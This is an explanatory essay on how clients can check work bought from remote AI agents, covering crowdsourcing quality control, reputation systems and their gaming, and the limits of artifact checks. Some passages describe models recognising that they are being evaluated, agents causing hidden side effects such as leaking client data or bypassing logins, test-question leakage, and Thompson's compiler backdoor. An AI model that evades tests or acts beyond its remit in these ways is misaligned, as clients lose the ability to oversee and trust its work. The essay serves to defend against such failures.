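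Choosing particular models can reduce shared mistakes. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, and some pairs shared far fewer than others. Kim and colleagues, however, found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a client can't safely generalize from either and would have to compare its own vendors on its own kind of work.

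A better approach is to change how the answer is produced. The firm could ask one vendor to estimate heat-pump sales from customs and production records, and another to add up the manufacturers' published figures. If both searched the web, they might find the same press release. For calculations, the firm can run an ordinary program instead of asking another model. Ghanem argues that such tools and formal proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of error they cover. A program that adds up regional sales, for example, won't detect a missing region.

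Adding people can also make the checking more independent, although people sometimes make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli draws answers at random from a pool of 100 people and treats them as interchangeable, so the estimate may be too high for a few colleagues with the same training. A person who sees the agents' answer first will be less independent, so the firm's analyst should look up the key figures before opening the reports.

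Ghanem proposes a way to test whether a checker shares a vendor's blind spots. The client compares how often the checker misses the vendor's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. If it misses 30% of the vendor's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a client who tested it only on planted errors would overestimate how well it works for that vendor. The planted errors need to be about as difficult to spot as the vendor's, because otherwise the ratio may be high only because they were easier.

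The client can estimate the all-wrong rate by giving all its vendors the same tasks with known answers. If at least one vendor is right on each of 50 tasks, the rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. That limit is slightly higher than the 5% that made unanimous answers unreliable in the example. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 tasks, so the test is likely to be worthwhile only for a client that regularly orders similar work.

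## What did crowdsourcing teach about workers whose work cannot be watched?

Long before companies could hire AI agents, they were testing strangers with questions whose answers they already knew. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, anyone can post small tasks, such as labelling an image, and pay people a few cents for each. The customer, called the requester, sees a worker's ID code and answer, but not the worker or how they did the task.

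In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid workers five cents to rate a Wikipedia article and say how it could be improved. Of the 210 comments, 102 were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article. Workers spent less than a minute on 64 of the ratings. But only eight of the 58 workers produced 73% of the suspicious responses.

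### Making cheating as much work as the task

For a second experiment, Kittur and his co-authors changed the task so that workers had to count an article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before rating it. The researchers could verify these answers, and a worker who had found them had already looked through the article. Inventing believable answers would take about as long as doing the task honestly.

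| | Original task | With verifiable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless written answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Correlation with ratings by expert Wikipedia administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The drop in useless answers is convincing, even though the two versions asked for somewhat different text. The evidence for better ratings is weaker, because with only 14 articles a rise from 0.50 to 0.66 could easily be due to chance.

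The heat-pump firm could copy this design by also asking for the number printed directly above each figure in its source. A person who has to open the page to find that number will probably copy the right figure too. But a language model can invent a believable number in a second, so the extra question doesn't slow down cheating and helps only if the client checks the answer.

### Gold questions

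A *gold question* is a task with a known answer that the requester mixes, unmarked, into real work to measure a worker's accuracy. If ten of the 100 images a worker labels are gold, the requester can estimate the worker's accuracy from those ten, with the same uncertainty as a spot check of ten items. An expert answers each gold question only once, and the requester can reuse it with thousands of workers.

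The method needs questions with a settled answer. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, note that requesters often have no such questions for open-ended work such as tagging or summarising. A market report has the same problem. The firm can ask for ten figures that its analyst has already looked up, but it has no settled answer to the question of whether it should enter the market.

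Gold questions can also train workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes a task in which workers drew boxes around objects in images and were less accurate on images that took more effort. Visible gold questions, which regularly told workers how accurate they were, were the only standard quality-control method in the study that improved the work. Some of the errors therefore probably came from workers who didn't know they were doing badly. Such feedback would help a remote agent only if the agent or its vendor kept it and used it in later jobs.

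Reusing gold questions makes them easier to recognise. If 50 workers each answer ten gold questions from a stock of 20, each gold question comes up 25 times on average, while an ordinary item that needs three answers comes up three times. Workers who tell each other which questions they have seen can pick out the repeated ones, answer those carefully and guess the rest. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes an attack of this kind, in which workers pool this information through shared software.

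Mechanical Turk made it easier for workers to recognize test questions, because they discussed tasks on forums and the same people did much of the work. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci found in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (2014) that the busiest tenth of workers in their sample had supplied 41% of the submissions. Such workers see the well-known test questions repeatedly. A requester can replace its gold questions often, but then loses much of the saving from reusing them.

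### Several answers to each question

Requesters also had several workers answer the same question and took the majority answer. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied when this *repeated labelling* is worth the money. If each worker is right 70% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, going from three workers to eleven improves accuracy only a little.

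A majority vote among workers of differing accuracy can be more or less accurate than the best worker alone. Three workers who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time produce a correct majority 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best one. With accuracies of 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right only 91% of the time, so the requester should hire just the best worker, if it can tell who that is.

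Sheng and colleagues then simulated workers who were right 60% of the time and used their answers to train classifiers on 12 datasets. Buying more answers for the items with the most divided votes produced less accurate labels in the long run than giving every item the same number of answers. Most of the money went to a few contested items, while items on which the workers had agreed on a wrong answer never got more answers. At 60% accuracy, three workers who give the same answer to a yes-or-no question are wrong 23% of the time.

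A better rule combined the uncertainty left by the votes on an item with the uncertainty in the item's predicted answer from a model trained on all the answers. Classifiers trained on answers collected this way averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number of answers. However, the simulated errors were independent, and Sheng and colleagues expected real workers' errors to be correlated.

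### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Giving better workers more weight seems to require gold questions, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do it without them. They were interested in patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. Suppose three workers check whether the cited source supports each of ten figures in the heat-pump report:

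| Figure | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | No | No | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A simplified version of the method, which assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, works like this:

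1. *Guess the answers.* Take the majority answer for each figure.
2. *Estimate each worker's accuracy.* A disagrees with the majority once, and B and C disagree with it twice each. A therefore seems to be right 90% of the time and the others 80%.
3. *Reweight the answers.* On figure 10, A's "no" has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. B and C each have odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1. The odds are therefore 16 to 9 in favour of "yes", a probability of 64%.
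4. *Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities.* For figure 10, B and C now get credit for 0.64 of a correct answer each, and A for 0.36.

| Pass | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that figure 10 is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 55% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 48% |
| Final | 95% | 72% | 28% |

The fourth pass overturns the majority on figure 10 because A agrees with B on seven figures and with C on seven, while B and C agree with each other on only six. The worker who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. Ten figures are too few to make the final 28% reliable, but it is a good reason to check figure 10 against its source.

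The full method replaces the single accuracy with an *error matrix*, which Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, describes in its software documentation. For each possible true answer, the matrix gives the probability of each answer the worker might give. If 80% of the figures are supported, a worker who always says "yes" is right 80% of the time. But the matrix shows that this worker is just as likely to say "yes" when a figure is unsupported, so the answer is not evidence that the figure is supported.

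### When the method trusts the wrong workers

The final probabilities in the example would fit the answers just as well if they were all reversed, with A right 5% of the time and B and C 28%. The method avoids this solution only because it starts from the majority answers. If most workers are wrong more often than right, it will choose the wrong answers and estimate high accuracy for the worst workers.

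Shared errors can make the method's estimates wrong even when every worker is usually right. Suppose B and C always give the same answer, and A disagrees with them on two of the ten figures. The first pass gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A 80%, and further passes don't change these estimates. But A could be right about those two figures if B and C both took theirs from the same outdated page. Because the method uses agreement as evidence of accuracy, workers can raise their scores by copying each other.

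AI judges have this problem too. Kohli tested nine judges and found that methods including Dawid-Skene hardly helped, even with access to the correct answers. On two further sets of language tasks, the best judge was right more often than the panel's majority, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one set and 91.2% to 88.7% on the other.

### Approval rates and pay

Mechanical Turk records the share of each worker's past answers that requesters have approved, and requesters can shut out workers below a threshold, often 95%. In *Reputation as a Sufficient Condition for Data Quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti found that workers with high approval rates rarely failed *attention checks*, questions such as "choose 'strongly disagree' here" that test whether someone is reading. But Rzeszotarski and Kittur point out that cheats could keep a high rate by picking tasks where requesters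 were unlikely to reject anything. An approval rate reflects only the faults that requesters noticed, and requesters who approve almost everything inflate it further.

The platform also had no public reputation system in 2011. *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011), a post on the blog Behind the Enemy Lines, argues that good workers therefore couldn't stand out. It calls the result a "market for lemons", in which buyers won't pay for quality they can't recognise. It says that effective wages of a dollar an hour or less were not uncommon.

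In a talk, Ipeirotis (2011), who also worked on repeated labelling, criticised paying only workers who reach a quality threshold, because good workers have no reason to exceed it and useful workers just below it get nothing. He proposed paying each worker according to how many workers of that quality it would take to reach the required accuracy. For example, a majority vote of three independent workers who are each 80% accurate is about as accurate as one worker at 90%, so if the work requires 90%, a worker at 80% would earn about a third of the full rate. A client could pay vendors this way, but only for work where a majority vote makes sense and the vendors' errors are largely independent.

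### Watching how people worked

Rzeszotarski and Kittur tried to judge answers by how workers had produced them. Their web page recorded clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, keystrokes and pauses, and they trained models to predict quality from these traces. They used three tasks:

- Workers picked the nouns from a list of 40 words. The traces predicted whether a submission passed a quality threshold 83.2% of the time. Predicting "pass" every time would have been right 63% of the time.
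- Workers supplied keywords for images. The traces identified cheating with 93.0% accuracy, but 85% of the submissions were honest, so calling everyone honest would have done almost as well. Predicted and actual quality ratings had a correlation of 0.59.
- Workers answered questions about a passage. Here the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26.

On the noun task, the traces alone predicted exact scores with a correlation of 0.33. Adding each worker's identity to the model's inputs raised the correlation to 0.89. Only 21 people made the 185 submissions, so the model had probably learned which workers were good at the task. For a requester who hires the same people repeatedly, a worker's past results may therefore be more useful than their mouse movements.

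A model trained on traces from the reading task also predicted scores on the noun task, with a correlation of 0.49. But the study didn't compare traces with gold questions or majority votes on the same work, so it can't show which is better. The models also needed some graded submissions to learn from, though grading a fifth of the submissions was enough. A later study, *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), used behavioural traces to weight each worker's vote.

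Requesters could collect these traces only because the work took place on their own web pages. A remote agent works on the vendor's machines, so any trace of its work has to come from the vendor.

### Workers who hand the task to a model

Language models made it easy for crowd workers to produce text that looked like careful work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They used recorded keystrokes and a classifier for model-written text to estimate that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and models do this task well, so the rate for other work could be very different.

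A follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues' *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the rate of model use at about 30% among workers who received no instructions about models. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. Model use also weakens repeated labelling, because if three workers paste the question into the same model, the requester pays for three answers but gets little more evidence than from one.

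For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood built a synthetic survey respondent, a program that uses a language model to answer questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing, including typos that it then corrected. Traces like those Rzeszotarski and Kittur collected are therefore weak evidence when a program is designed to fake them.

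Attention checks worked because a person who reads the instructions probably reads the rest of the survey too. A language model processes every word whether or not its answers are good, so a perfect score is almost no evidence of the quality of its work. The same applies to other tests designed to catch careless people. A client should test an agent for mistakes that agents make, such as citing a page for a figure that isn't on it.

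### How agents differ from crowd workers

Some of the old methods work better on agents than on people. An agent doesn't get tired or bored after 300 gold questions, and it can often answer them within hours. If a vendor runs many copies of the same agent, a client who tests one copy also learns about the others, whereas a requester had to test every new worker separately.

But copies of an agent also share faults. In Kittur's first experiment, the requester could have removed most of the bad responses by blocking eight people. Blocking one copy achieves nothing if its replacement runs the same model with the same instructions. Ten runs by one vendor's agent also shouldn't be counted as ten workers in the Dawid-Skene method, because it would treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The client should combine the ten results into a single answer before comparing vendors.

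Test results also go out of date when the vendor changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, which it can do without telling the client. A client that tests only once, before signing the contract, may therefore be relying on an outdated score. It can guard against this by putting a few gold questions into every order.

Like experienced crowd workers, models can sometimes recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model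 said it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure excludes any cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so.

Both measurements are a year or more old, so the rates for current models may well be higher. They also come from researchers' tests, many of which contain artificial situations that make them recognizable as tests. A gold figure in a list of 200 need not look unusual, especially if the client takes it from its own recent work. The client should avoid published test questions, because the answers may be in the model's training data.

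The greater risk may be that the vendor recognizes the gold figures. Crowd workers needed a forum or shared software to discover which questions kept coming back, but a vendor can find repeats by searching its own records. It could then store the correct answers, and every copy of its agent would pass. The heat-pump firm should therefore use each gold figure only once with each vendor, and not reveal afterwards which figures were gold.

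## Can a vendor's past record replace checking?

The heat-pump firm might need fewer checks if it hired a vendor with hundreds of satisfied clients. A long record is evidence of how good the vendor's work has been, and it also gives the vendor a reputation to lose.

### Why a good name can keep a vendor honest

Suppose a vendor makes $20 of profit on an honest market report and can save another $40 by inventing some of the figures. After each report there is a 90% chance that another order follows, so the vendor can expect nine more orders, worth $180. If clients leave for good once they catch it cheating, and they catch a bad report with probability *p*, honesty pays when

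*p* × $180 ≥ $40,

which means that *p* must be at least 22%. This is the earlier deterrence condition with future profit in place of a deposit. If the chance of another order is only 50%, the vendor can expect just one more, worth $20, and cheating pays even if the client always catches it.

Few clients will order nine more market reports. A reputation system solves this by letting other clients know when a vendor cheats, so that the vendor loses orders from them too. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this with players who meet a new partner each round and can see everyone's history. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. Suppose the cheat's next partner punishes them, and the cheat accepts this to regain good standing. Cheating then gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next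 round, because the cheat loses 1 instead of earning 1. Cooperation is therefore stable as long as no more than half the players leave the market after each round.

### What a reputation was worth on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much more buyers would pay a seller with a good reputation. An established dealer in vintage postcards, with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. He gave the same service under every name.

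Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established seller. He sold 63% of his lots under his own name and 56% under the new names. The price difference was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1% to 19%. Most of the 15 earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues reviewed also found that good feedback helped sellers, though their estimates of the benefit varied.

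In a second experiment, the researchers bought some of the dealer's lots themselves and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. These complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay over 35 further pairs, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Real complaints about new sellers predicted later problems. On eBay in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record had a problem with their next sale 0.71% of the time, compared with 2.50% for those with one earlier complaint or neutral rating. Buyers therefore seem to have given the complaints less weight than they should have.

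Ratings can still be informative if analysed properly. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

### Why ratings drift upwards

On a large online labour market, the share of workers who received a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, asked how much of the rise reflected better work. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but much less than the star ratings had risen. They estimate that more than half of the rise was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in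 2015.

The platform also began to ask employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% had publicly given that worker at least four stars. They may have feared retaliation, since an angry worker can complain or refuse further help. Sellers can also pay buyers not to leave bad reviews. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment.

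Ten months later the platform started to publish averages of the private ratings, in batches that usually hid who had given which score, so employers had little reason to fear retaliation. The scores still began to rise immediately, while the written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers didn't want to harm the worker's prospects. As ratings rise, four stars becomes a worse mark, which makes employers even more reluctant to give it.

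An AI agent that rates vendors for a client may not share this reluctance. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates agents buying from one another, but it doesn't settle the question because it instructs the buyers to rate honestly. A firm that wants to keep working with a vendor may well give its agent different instructions.

### New names and borrowed names

A reputation deters cheating only if the cheater can't escape it by changing names. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players who can change names freely can cheat every round and always look like newcomers. The remedy is to treat newcomers worse at first. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention achieves much more cooperation in a large market where players can change names freely and there are occasional mistakes or malicious players.

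If the eBay premium applied here, an established vendor could charge $8.10 more than a new one for a $100 report, so its name would be worth at most about $73 over the nine expected orders. A vendor that can immediately reopen under another name would risk only this $73, not the full $180, so clients would have to catch 55% of bad reports, rather than 22%, to make cheating unprofitable.

Entry fees also discourage name changes, but they exclude honest vendors that expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose an anonymous identifier that each person can obtain only once per market. The closest existing equivalent for a business is a company registration, but the owner can usually register another company.

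A vendor can also build a good record on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. Two hundred honest $5 jobs make an impressive record, but the vendor loses little by ruining it compared with what it gains by cheating on a $50,000 job. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied weights each rating by the value of the contract and gives more prominence to the last six months. This helps, but the next job can always be larger than all the previous ones. *Harvesting Ratings* analyses a related strategy, in which a low-quality newcomer charges little at first. Because customers rate value for money, later customers can't tell whether the good ratings came from quality or from the discount.

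### A public registry of agents and ratings

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to publish ratings of AI agents through ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. A Reputation Registry holds clients' ratings. A Validation Registry is meant to hold verdicts from independent checkers, who might repeat the work or verify a cryptographic proof.

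*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. It found about 173,000 registered agents, most of them empty placeholders.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
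| Ratings that cite a payment or a task | 1.3% | about 0% | 0.7% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On eBay, only people who have completed a transaction can rate each other. In ERC-8004, any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators can leave a rating, but the owner can get around this by opening another account. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment customers normally use to buy an agent's services.

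Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This isn't conclusive, because unrelated people may get their first coins from the same service. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks much more like software than like customers.

The scores also measure different things. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5, others rate from 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function accepts almost any number and takes the mean, so a rival can ruin a vendor's average with one false rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. If the function used the median, an attacker would need to control about half the ratings to do the same.

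ERC-8004's designers intended the registry to be minimal. Its specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and lets clients, or services they use, choose which reviewers to count. But Xiong and colleagues found no established system for rating the reviewers. They recommend that each rating cite a verifiable payment or task, and that the registry limit the total influence of accounts with the same funder. Requiring payment would make fake reviews more expensive, though a vendor could still buy its own services and get most of the money back.

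An agent's identity in the registry is a transferable token, and the agent's ratings are attached to that identity. Someone could therefore sell an agent's good record along with the token.

The Validation Registry could be more useful to clients, because it would hold the results of checks instead of opinions. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the main networks by mid-May. The recorded results would also be no more reliable than the checks that produced them.

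### Faults that no buyer notices

Even honest ratings from real customers reflect only what those customers noticed. If 5% of a vendor's jobs are faulty and clients notice one fault in five, they complain about 1% of the jobs, and the record shows 99% success. The postcard buyers could compare the cards with the description, but a client who never opens a report's sources can't tell whether its figures are invented.

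| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty jobs | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of faults that clients notice | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Success rate on the record | 99% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Vendor C does the worst work but has a better record than A because C's faults are harder to notice. Ratings can therefore reward a vendor for reports that look well sourced even when they aren't.

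Unnoticed faults also make a clean record weak evidence. Suppose a client knows that a vendor is like either A or B and considers both equally likely. A vendor like A completes 100 jobs without a complaint 37% of the time, and one like B 82% of the time. A clean record of 100 jobs therefore raises the probability that the vendor is like B only from 50% to 69%. If clients noticed every fault, the same record would raise it to 98%.

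The deterrent also weakens when clients miss faults. The vendor in the first example stays honest if clients catch at least 22% of its bad reports, and clients who catch 20% fall just short of that.

### The model behind the name can change

A vendor can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and the old agent's ratings are then weak evidence about the new one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's identity should include its model or software version, along with its operator, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

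If the record starts again with every version, however, it may never get long enough to be useful. A vendor that changes models every month and has 50 jobs checked in that time can never show that its fault rate is below about 6%, even if no check finds a fault. A record that continues across versions mixes the work of different models. A client could look at both records, and give the older results less weight when the models differ a lot.

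Good work on one task doesn't guarantee good work on another. An agent that is excellent at summarising published market data may be poor at estimating unpublished prices. An average rating over all tasks hides such differences.

Vendors also advertise their models' positions on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants added about 100 points to the top score. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of its comparisons. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several copies of the same model can help, because one of them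 will score higher by chance.

A model may also be better adapted to the leaderboard than to other work. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can overfit models to the formats and subjects popular with Chatbot Arena's voters. These leaderboards test a model's answers to short questions, while a client of a remote agent buys the work of a whole system, with its tools, instructions and subcontractors.

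### Credentials, marketplaces, certificates and insurance

A client can sign a statement about a finished job, such as "We checked 50 figures in this report and found one error", and give it to the vendor to show to others. This signed *credential* is better evidence than a star rating because it names the client and describes the check. ERC-8004 has optional fields for linking a rating to a payment or to a task in A2A, but almost nobody fills them in.

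As with private testing on Chatbot Arena, a vendor can collect 50 credentials and show only the best 20. To rule this out, a client would need to see a complete, numbered list of the vendor's jobs, including those with no credential. The vendor may have good reason to refuse, because the list could reveal its other clients.

A marketplace that handles every order already has such a list. The operator can require each vendor to prove its legal identity, accept ratings only from paying customers and remove vendors that cheat. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied also settles disputes and certifies workers' skills, yet its ratings became inflated. An operator that earns a commission on each sale may also not want to make its vendors look bad.

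In *certification*, an outside auditor checks the vendor against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Such a certificate can show that a vendor has procedures for testing its agents and handling complaints, but not that a particular report is correct. A certificate for the agent itself would be better evidence of the quality of its work, but would be out of date as soon as the vendor changed the agent substantially.

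*Insurance* can compensate a client for a bad report and gives the insurer a reason to examine the vendor before setting a price. But insurers, like raters, learn only about faults that somebody discovers. If 5% of reports are faulty, clients can prove one fault in five, and the insurer pays $2,000 for each proven fault, it expects to pay $20 per report. If every fault does $2,000 of damage, the expected harm is $100 per report. A vendor with well-hidden faults would pay a low premium, so a low premium doesn't prove quality.

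### Do agents choose vendors well?

Agents could read thousands of reviews and compare far more vendors than a person would. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University tested how agents choose in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest restaurant or building contractor that met all the customer's requirements. When given the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

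When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses. The models also accepted the first of three offers to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, so in such a market a fast reply helps a vendor more than a good record does.

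Some businesses added false awards or invented customer reviews to their descriptions. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly ignored these, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent more money to the businesses that lied. A model's strength in one area was also a poor guide to its strength in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time.

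Newer models may choose better. But the simulated market had no genuine ratings, and agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would use a genuine record well. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it uses data on real Amazon sellers. Without special instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano tended to choose sellers with high ratings. When the researchers told it to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Asking an agent to "find a cheap market report" may therefore lead it to give less weight to the vendors' records.

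Selling agents also respond to their reputation only if someone tells them about it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants write product listings, and buyers can't see the products' true qualities. When a merchant's reputation falls, the researchers' software adds an instruction to undo whatever the merchant has just changed. One version keeps this instruction permanently, so that the merchant doesn't return to its old behaviour once its reputation recovers. Vendors have to build this memory into their agents because, unlike human sellers, the agents wouldn't otherwise remember what they had learned.

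### The client's own record

A client can avoid fake reviews by relying on its own experience. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a simulated market in which each user's agent keeps a separate history of every platform it buys from. After a purchase, the agent compares the platform's promises with the user's review and stores the result. It keeps only the most recent entries and doesn't share them with other users' agents, so a rival can't corrupt the history with false complaints. But a private history grows slowly, and if it relies on the user's impressions, it misses the same hidden faults as public ratings.

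The heat-pump firm can do better by recording its spot-check results. If it checks ten random figures in each of 30 reports from one vendor and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the figures in those reports were wrong. It can then reasonably check fewer figures in the next report, as BOINC does with computers that have passed many comparisons. It should return to ten when the vendor announces a new model, and check more than ten when an order is much more valuable than usual. It should never stop checking entirely, because vendors sometimes change models without announcing it.

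## What can a remote agent do that its artifact does not show?

Checking an artifact measures the quality of the work, but it can miss the agent's side effects entirely. The heat-pump firm could check 300 of a vendor's figures, find every one correct, and never learn that the agent had broken into a government server to get one of them.

### Two runs, one file

Suppose an agent writes a market report in two separate runs. In the first, it only reads public web pages. In the second, it also copies the firm's sales plans to an outside server. Both runs return files that are identical to the last byte, so a check that uses only the file must give the same verdict for both. If the check involves chance, as a spot check does, the probability of each verdict is the same for both runs.

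A stricter check can't distinguish two runs that return identical files. A proof that every total is right would hold for both, and two other vendors would agree with both. Penalties don't help either, because they deter cheating only if a cheat is more likely than an honest vendor to fail the check, and identical files are equally likely to fail.

The argument covers only checks that use the artifact and facts the run couldn't have affected. It doesn't cover checks that use a server log, because the log would differ between the two runs. Many harmful runs also leave evidence in the artifact. If an agent takes figures from a private database and puts one in the report, the firm may notice that no public source contains it. But the firm can't rely on this, since the agent may take the data and not use it.

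### What can stay hidden

An agent might get around the login of a trade association's database, or paste the firm's sales plans into another company's chatbot to have them summarised. Human contractors have also put confidential data into chatbots. *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims’ data to ChatGPT* (Dissent, 2025) describes a leak from an Australian housing programme that became public more than six months after it happened.

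The vendor might also pass the job to a subcontractor without asking. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain of agents, each may carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger its safety filters, without considering whether the instruction suits the original client. An agent with a payment card might buy a database subscription that renews every month. It might also leave behind a new user account, an access key or a rule that forwards the firm's email.

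Contractors can do lasting damage by accident too. Information Age's *Software dev accidentally leaks Australian govt documents* (2025) reports that an outside developer hired to work on a government agency's website exposed private documents on the public internet.

### Backdoors are in the artifact

A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a program, such as a second password that works on every account. It is part of the delivered file, unlike a side effect, so the client has the evidence even if nobody finds it.

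Reading the source code may not be enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A *compiler* is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. Thompson's attack has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a second password.
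2. Change it again so that whenever it translates a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Translate the altered compiler once, then restore its source code to the original.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the altered compiler still puts the backdoor into every login program it compiles, and puts both of its own alterations into every new compiler it compiles.

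The machine code still differs from what an honest compiler would produce. In 2005, David Wheeler described a test based on this difference, called *diverse double-compiling*. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler's machine code. If the unrelated compiler is honest and the same input always produces the same output, any difference shows that the suspect compiler doesn't match its source code.

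The heat-pump firm can avoid this problem by ordering source code and building the web shop with its own compiler. A reviewer still has to find any backdoor in the source code.

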